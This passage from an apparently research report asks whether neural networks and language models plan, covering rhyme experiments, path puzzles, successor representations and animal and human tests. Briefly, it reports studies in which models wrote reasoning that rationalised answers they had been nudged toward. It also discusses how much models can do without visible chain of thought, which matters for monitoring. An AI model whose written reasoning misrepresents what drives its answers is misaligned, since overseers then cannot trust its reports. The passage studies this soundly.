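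Even in Gemma-3-27B, these patching results establish only forward planning, because Ma and Rui counted final rhymes and didn't measure whether the preceding words had changed to fit them. The model might also encode a rhyme sound at the line break rather than a chosen word. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" feature is more specific, so it is stronger evidence that the model has chosen a word.

Anthropic researchers later repeated the rabbit experiment on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to turn those descriptions back into activations. The description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to mention a mouse, converted both versions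 into activations, and added the difference to the model's original activations. The model's most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The descriptions can also include false details. The researchers had also changed "carrots" to "cheese", so they may have altered the model's representation of the poem's subject along with its planned ending. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so the newer model may have seen it in training. The result suggests that the mechanism persists in larger models, but it is weaker evidence than the original experiment.

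### Whether a target word amounts to a plan

A plan needs a way of reaching the target word as well as the target itself. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the target affects the words leading up to it, since the model writes a comparison when the target is "rabbit" but not when it is "habit". Both candidates are also active at once, which looks like the beginning of a search. But planning requires the model to evaluate candidates by their predicted consequences. It would have to represent how well a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out and choose the word for that reason. Nobody has shown that it does this, and it may choose "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

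In the Sokoban network, competing routes gain or lose strength depending on whether they reach a target or run into a wall. The language model has no known signal that a line would fail. As far as is known, the strengths of "rabbit" and "habit" reflect the rhyme and perhaps the subject of the poem.

Considering consequences is more useful to a language model when it has to find a route. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared small models trained on text from a formal grammar with models trained to find paths. In the grammar models, the computation before the first output contained information mainly about the next few tokens, while in the path-finding models it also contained information about later ones. This correlation doesn't show whether the models compared paths.

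In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a puzzle that requires looking ahead. Several branches of equal length lead from a starting point. One might run through A, B and C, and another through D, E and F. The model receives the list of connections and a target, such as F, and must name the first point on the way there, which is D here. Nothing near the start distinguishes the branches, so the model has to trace the connection between D and F within one forward pass.

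A small transformer trained from scratch did detectably better than guessing on puzzles of up to three steps. By this standard, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given a few examples and no chance to write out its reasoning. Models trained only on six-step puzzles learned nothing useful, but some trained on shorter ones could then solve puzzles of up to eight steps. The main obstacle therefore seems to be discovering the method from right and wrong answers alone. In earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on easy and hard puzzles together learned to search at least 15 steps ahead.

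These models look ahead, but they may not compare routes. When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the target and the start, in backward order. When the larger models made mistakes, they often named a point on the right branch but too far along it, as if they had traced the path back from the target and stopped early. Tracing back from the target follows one route without examining the others. The equivalent in the counter game is the program that starts from the goal of leaving four counters and works out its move from that, without playing out the alternatives.

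### Plans written out in text

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write down each step of the tracing, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. Each written token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the model can spread the computation over many passes. The most capable language models now routinely use this kind of written reasoning, known as a chain of thought.

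A model can also write out the comparison of options that is hard to find in its activations. With seven counters on the table, it might write that taking one leaves six, so the opponent can take two, leaving the model with four, a losing position. It might then write that taking three leaves the opponent with four, which wins. If it takes three because of what it has written, the system has formed two courses of action, evaluated them by their consequences and acted on the result. This meets the report's definition of planning, even if each forward pass only continued the text sensibly. As with AlphaZero, the complete system can plan whether or not the network does so in one pass, but here the model itself produces both the possible moves and the judgements about them.

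A model may write a comparison that has no influence on its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) nudged models toward wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Maar and colleagues, who discuss this study, regard this as another instance of backward planning, because the answer shapes the reasoning. The written text looks like a plan but is closer to a rationalisation. Such rationalisation is less likely when a task requires more steps than the model can carry out in one pass, because the model then needs the text to reach the answer.

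Written plans can be very long. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems in subjects including chemistry, mathematics and chess, each of which requires tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Each step is manageable on its own, so much of the difficulty is in organising the steps.

People who monitor a model's reasoning can read only what it writes, so how much it can do without writing matters for safety. Gould, Ward and colleagues gave models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and did not let them reason in text. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. On software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, it has doubled about twice as fast. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier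 AI Models*, most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single forward pass. The benchmarks cover recall and many kinds of reasoning and don't measure planning separately, but the results suggest that current models' longest plans are mostly in their text.

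## Comparing the cases: tests that separate planning from stored predictions

A network whose activations contain its future moves may have planned them, or it may have learned in training where its own behaviour usually leads. In the second case, Leela marks h4 because rooks tend to end up there in similar positions, and the Sokoban arrows show where boxes tend to go. Probe scores can't rule this out. Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the network went on to do there in the rest of the level, so perfectly accurate predictions would get a perfect score whether they came from planning or from habits learned in training.

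Stored predictions are harder to rule out as an alternative to planning than a table of moves, because they concern the future, affect the choice of action, and let an agent adapt immediately to some changes it has never encountered. One version of this alternative, suggested for Leela, is that the network recognises patterns several moves long. Psychologists and neuroscientists have faced the same problem in studying rats and people, and their tests can be applied to networks with some changes.

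### The successor representation

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish a predictive model from a predictive representation. An agent can run a predictive model forward to answer almost any question about the future, given enough time. A predictive representation stores the answers to a few such questions. The best-studied one is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state if the agent keeps behaving as usual, counting later visits less.

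Let T(s, s′) be the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ when it behaves as usual. T² gives the same probabilities for two steps ahead, T³ for three, and so on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each further step count for less. The identity matrix I stands for the present state. The expected visits are then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

If r lists the reward in each state, the value of each state is the discounted total of the rewards the agent can expect from there:

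V = Mr

An agent with M can compute a state's value in one round of multiplying and adding, while an agent that starts from T has to work through the steps (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017, *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*). The drawback of M is the memory it needs, since it has an entry for every pair of states.

In a small example, an agent at the start of a maze can go left or right. Left leads to L and then to X, where the reward is 1. Right leads to R and then to Y, where the reward is 5. The run ends at X or Y, and γ is 0.9. We can count "start, going left" and "start, going right" as separate states so that each choice has its own row in M.

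| Row of M | L | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, going left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Start, going right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

X is two steps from the start, so a visit there counts for 0.9² = 0.81. Going left is therefore worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, and going right is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state instead, which turns these values into 0.9 and 4.5 but doesn't affect any of the choices below.)

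Three different agents could have learned to go right here. A habit agent stores only the two action values. A successor agent stores M and r. A recomputing agent stores T and r, and works out the consequences of its actions before each choice. The table shows each agent's values for left and right, in that order, after each of two different changes.

| Agent | Before any change | X's reward rises to 10 | L now leads to Y, and R to X |
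|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.81, 4.05: right | 0.81, 4.05: right | 0.81, 4.05: right |
| Successor | 0.81, 4.05: right | 8.1, 4.05: left | 0.81, 4.05: right |
| Recomputing | 0.81, 4.05: right | 8.1, 4.05: left | 4.05, 0.81: left |

The agents discover each change where it occurs. To learn the new reward, they start directly on X and receive 10 instead of 1. The successor agent corrects one entry of r, which immediately raises the value of going left. The habit agent has no separate record of X's reward, so its stored value for going left can't improve until it goes left from the start again.

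For the new transitions, someone puts the agents on L and on R with the original rewards in place, and lets them see where each now leads. When the successor agent moves from s to s′, it learns by the rule

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

where α is a learning rate and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for s and zeros elsewhere. The rule changes only the row of the state the agent has just left. Seeing L lead to Y corrects the row for L, but the row for "start, going left" still has 0.81 under X and 0 under Y. The successor agent therefore goes right and collects 1 instead of 5.

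The difference can disappear if the change is too close. A successor agent that also looked one step ahead would see that left leads to L, consult the corrected row for L, and choose correctly. The change therefore has to be further away than a short look-ahead can reach. Russek and colleagues gave their simulated agents one step of look-ahead and put a barrier well beyond it. On its first trip from the start, the successor agent still headed for the barrier.

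A successor agent can also fail when only a reward changes. Suppose L has another exit, to Z, which the agent never takes because Z is empty. If a reward of 20 appears at Z, going left is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. But M describes usual behaviour, so its entry for Z is 0, and the agent ignores the new reward. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tests people on changes like this in its policy revaluation condition, where the path that was worst during learning becomes the best.

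M also complicates probing because it contains all the information in T, which equals (I − M⁻¹)/γ. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover T from an agent that never uses T to make choices.

### Tests on rats and people

Edward Tolman and other psychologists let rats wander through a maze with no food in it, and the rats' errors hardly fell. When food appeared at the goal 3 to 11 days later, these rats did better than rats that had found food there from their first run. Psychologists call this latent learning. Tolman took it as evidence that the rats had built a map of the maze.

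A successor agent can do the same, because only the rewards changed in this experiment. Russek and colleagues had one explore a simulated maze at random, then repeatedly placed it at a spot with a reward. When first tested from the start of the maze, it could take the shortest path to that spot, while the habit agent had learned nothing about how to get there.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reports latent learning in a neural network that stores predictions of this kind. The network explored for 50 trials without a reward and then learned to reach a reward faster than a network that had not explored. It also reproduced Karn and Munn's finding that rats benefited more when each exploration ended at the future location of the food than when the experimenters removed them from arbitrary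 places. Stored predictions depend on where past behaviour led, which would explain the difference.

Tolman's detour experiments changed the transitions instead. The animal learns a path to food, and then a barrier blocks the path. The animal meets the barrier only from close by, and the test is whether it takes the best remaining route the next time it starts from the beginning. Russek and colleagues cite some early evidence that animals can do this, and conclude that stored successor predictions can't fully explain animal behaviour.

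The best-known test on people is the two-step task from *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011). Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On every trial they chose between two options, A and B. A led to one screen 70 percent of the time and to a second screen 30 percent of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

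Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose an agent chooses A, lands on B's usual screen, and wins money there. An agent that simply repeats rewarded choices becomes more likely to choose A, while one that uses the transition probabilities becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to that screen more often. For the second agent, if the win raises the screen's value by one unit, it raises B's value by 0.7 and A's by 0.3.

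People used both strategies. A win generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each participant's choices, the median weights were 61 percent for repeating rewarded choices and 39 percent for using values computed from the transitions.

This is good evidence against pure habit, but it doesn't separate planning from stored predictions. The 70 percent rule never changes during the task, so M stays correct and a successor agent responds to a rare transition just as a planner would. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, also note that sophisticated learning without a model can look like planning, and that planning with mistaken beliefs about the task can look like habit. Earnings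 don't distinguish the two either, because planning didn't improve performance on this task in the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested the distinction directly, with a design much like the example of L and R. People first learned two chains of three states, with a larger reward at the end of one chain. In a second round of learning, they started at the middle states and never saw the starting states. In one condition, the rewards at the ends of the chains had changed places. In another, the rewards stayed where they were, but each middle state now led to the other chain's final state. Either change made the formerly worse starting state the better one. Finally, people said which starting state they preferred.

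A successor agent should change its preference only after the rewards change, while a recomputing agent should change it equally after a change in rewards or transitions. People changed their preferences in both conditions, but more after the rewards changed. They showed the same difference in a second experiment, in which they chose their own moves through the states. These results most naturally suggest that people combine stored predictions with some recomputation.

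Another reading is that people plan but learn new transitions less well than new rewards. The study of high-risk drinking simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. This planner would do worse after a change in transitions because it had not fully learned the change. To rule this out, an experimenter has to check that the subject has learned the new transition where it occurs before testing the choice that depends on it.

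An agent can also pass the transition test without planning at the moment of choice. Russek and colleagues point out that it can replay remembered moves between the change and the test, updating its stored predictions until they are right again, and then look up the answer when it has to choose. This replay is background planning, so the test has to leave no time for it.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a continuum between the two strategies. At one end, an agent simulates one transition at a time. At the other, it uses M to jump over the whole future in a single step. In between, it simulates several steps at a time. This intermediate strategy may best describe strong chess players, and perhaps Leela. A network could store what usually follows a knight sacrifice and still work out how that sequence combines with another.

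### Adapting the tests to a network that sees the whole board

In these experiments, the subject learns about a change in one place and has to work out how it affects a choice made somewhere else. A chess or Sokoban network, by contrast, receives the whole board in every forward pass. If researchers add a wall to a Sokoban board, the wall is part of the input when the network computes its route. The network was trained on boards with walls in many places, so it could have learned to predict the usual route directly from the board. A new wall would then change the prediction without any comparison of routes. The Sokoban network's rerouting around an added wall is therefore weaker evidence of planning than a rat's detour.

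A closer equivalent leaves the board alone and changes the network's internal record of a rule or a goal:

1. Find the activations or weights that represent one local consequence, such as a push moving a box to the next square, or one goal, such as the location of a target.
2. Choose a position in which changing that record should alter the best first move, although the change concerns something several moves away.
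3. Use an ordinary search program, with the changed rule or goal, to work out the new plan and the new first move.
4. Make the change inside the network, and check whether its represented plan and its actual move both change to match.
5. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size, and with changes that should make no difference, such as blocking a square that no useful route crosses.

The researchers must change the network's record of a target's location without editing the arrows that represent its plan, since editing the arrows tests only whether the network follows them. If the network then produces new arrows to the new location, it has computed what the change implies.

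Sokoban is the easiest place to try this, because some of the network's channels mark the targets. Researchers could erase the mark on one square and write it on another. They could also make a distant square on the preferred route look blocked and check whether the player starts on the other route. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test when they reversed the signal that a route had hit a wall. The network kept the route, as expected if it uses that signal to judge routes. They didn't measure whether the player then made a different move.

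Jenner and colleagues blocked the attention heads in Leela that carry information about what a piece could do from its future square, which made the correct move less likely. This resembles a change in transitions, but it only removes a consequence, and removing almost anything useful can make a good move less likely. Substituting a different consequence would be a better test, because researchers could predict which move should become more likely. In the knight puzzle, for example, they could make the network treat h4 as guarded. Leela should then abandon the sacrifice for the move a search program prefers when the rook can't safely use h4.

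A pattern recogniser might still pass this test if it had learned that the sacrifice fails when something guards h4. A test that changed a rule, such as how rooks move, would be harder to pass from memory because no training example covers the new rule. But the unfamiliar rule could push the network into a state it never normally reaches, where failure would reveal little. In Sokoban, a wall in an unexpected place is a reasonable compromise between these two problems because walls appeared almost everywhere in training, though chess offers fewer changes of that kind.

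The path puzzles for language models avoid much of this difficulty. Each puzzle lists its own connections, so training can't have stored where a particular point leads. Researchers could also edit the model's internal record of two connections. In the earlier example, the branches are A, B, C and D, E, F, and the target is F. Swapping the last connections, so that B leads to F and E leads to C, should change the answer from D to A. This test has the same form as the L and R example. Passing it would show that the model computes where connections lead, but a model could pass by tracing just one path backward from the target.

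AlphaZero with search is a useful reference point because its transition model is ordinary code. If someone changed one rule in that code, the search would immediately follow lines under the new rule. The network would still suggest moves and evaluate positions based on the old rules, so AlphaZero would adapt only as far as the search could correct the network's outputs.

### The cases side by side

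In the table below, "not tested" means that the studies covered earlier did not include the test. "Not found" means that researchers ran the test and got a negative result. "Unclear" means that the relevant evidence fits more than one explanation. "Given" means that the input already states the position or the text. "Fixed" means that the network does the same amount of computation for every output, so researchers can't simply give it more time.

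| Network | State readable | State used | Future readable | Future used | Alternatives compared | Response to changed consequences | Gain from extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, eight layers | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Fixed |
| Othello-GPT, one layer | Yes | Not found | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Fixed |
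| AlphaZero's network | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Fixed |
| Leela's network | Given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Removal only | Fixed |
| Sokoban network (DRC) | Given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plan only | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Given | Traced only | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Goal only | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B, rhymes | Given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
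| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, rhymes | Given | Yes | Yes | Not found | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

AlphaZero's "partly" entry refers to the experiments that steered its network with familiar strategic themes. For Claude, "traced only" means that researchers traced the influence of the rhyme sound through a simplified copy of the model, but their interventions changed the planned word. "Goal only" means that when the researchers inserted a new final word, the words before it changed to fit, but the researchers didn't change what the model expected to follow from a particular wording. The entries for the future in the last two rows refer to the line break.

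The two "not found" entries apply only to the specific tests used. The one-layer Othello network might use the board in some form the probe missed, and the Qwen and Llama models may still prepare for the rhyme later in the line. Neither result is evidence about the untested columns.

### What can pass each test without planning

Information that a network never uses can pass the test for a readable state, as in the one-layer Othello network. In the counter game, the program that divides the pile by four passes the test for a used state.

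A future can be readable because the network stores predictions or because the present largely determines what follows. Stored predictions also pass the test for a used future. Changing the 0.81 under Y to zero in the successor agent's row for going right makes the agent go left, so its choice depends on a represented future. The patching results for Leela and the edited rhymes therefore show look-ahead, but not how each network obtained the future it uses.

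The Sokoban edits provide slightly more evidence of planning. After Bush and colleagues inserted the first arrow of a long route, the network filled in the rest. A fixed store of predictions would have changed only where they edited it. But a network that had learned to complete partial routes could also have filled in the rest without evaluating the route.

The successor agent even compares the values of its two options, 0.81 and 4.05, and takes the larger. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Bush and colleagues' definition lets an agent predict consequences by any method, and the successor agent does evaluate its options by where they lead. But a row of M summarizes visits and doesn't contain a course of action, and the agent can't use it to consider a sequence of moves it wouldn't normally make. The agent therefore falls short of planning, though by less than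 a table of moves does. In a network, separate pattern detectors whose scores are combined only at the output could also look like they are comparing alternatives.

Adapting to changed consequences is stronger evidence of planning for some changes than for others. A system can adapt to most changes in reward using stored predictions alone. In a language model, inserting "green" as a final word might call up phrases that often precede it, without the model evaluating how the line will turn out. Adapting to a change in transitions is harder, but replay, a short look-ahead or a learned rule for the new board can each be enough.

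An agent can also recompute its predictions without considering new courses of action. Russek and colleagues describe one that stores T and computes M from it just before each choice. It would pass the transition test, because it takes the detour when a barrier appears. It would also benefit from extra computation, because each extra term in the sum I + γT + γ²T² + … extends its predictions by one step. But T still describes the agent's usual behaviour, so the agent would miss the reward at Z. Researchers also need to give networks a version of that test, in which the best plan uses moves the network almost never makes.

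A gain from extra computation need not come from planning either, as discussed in the Sokoban section. Researchers studying human chess players have faced a similar problem. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which players had to move quickly or count backwards while choosing a move. These constraints affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts search more deeply. Other studies found no difference in how experts and novices search, and attribute expertise to recognising patterns.

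Looking at where the extra time helps is more informative. In a study of more than 12 million online games, players tended to think longer in positions where a deep search led to a better move than a shallow one, and stronger players showed this tendency more. Researchers could likewise check whether a network gains most from extra computation where deeper search changes the answer. The Sokoban network's extra time is only weakly related to the amount of work A* does, which counts against a search like A*. It doesn't necessarily count against a search that builds routes from both ends, because different levels would probably be hard for that kind of search.

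All of these tests look inside the network or change it, but a theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 relies on behaviour alone. It applies to any agent that comes close to the best possible success rate on a sufficiently wide range of goals, including goals with many steps. One can recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, and more accurately the longer the goals it can handle. For example, one can have the agent choose whether to aim for an action to have a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. One can then estimate the probability of that result from the value of k at which the agent's preference changes. General competence of this kind therefore implies a world model, in the sense that includes transitions. The agent need not plan, though, because an enormous table listing the right action for every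 state and goal would also satisfy the theorem. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who define world models by a network's internals, deliberately exclude lookup tables, however well they perform. The converse of the theorem doesn't follow, because a system can represent its world accurately without using that representation to pursue goals. The Othello-GPT trained on random games is the most likely example.
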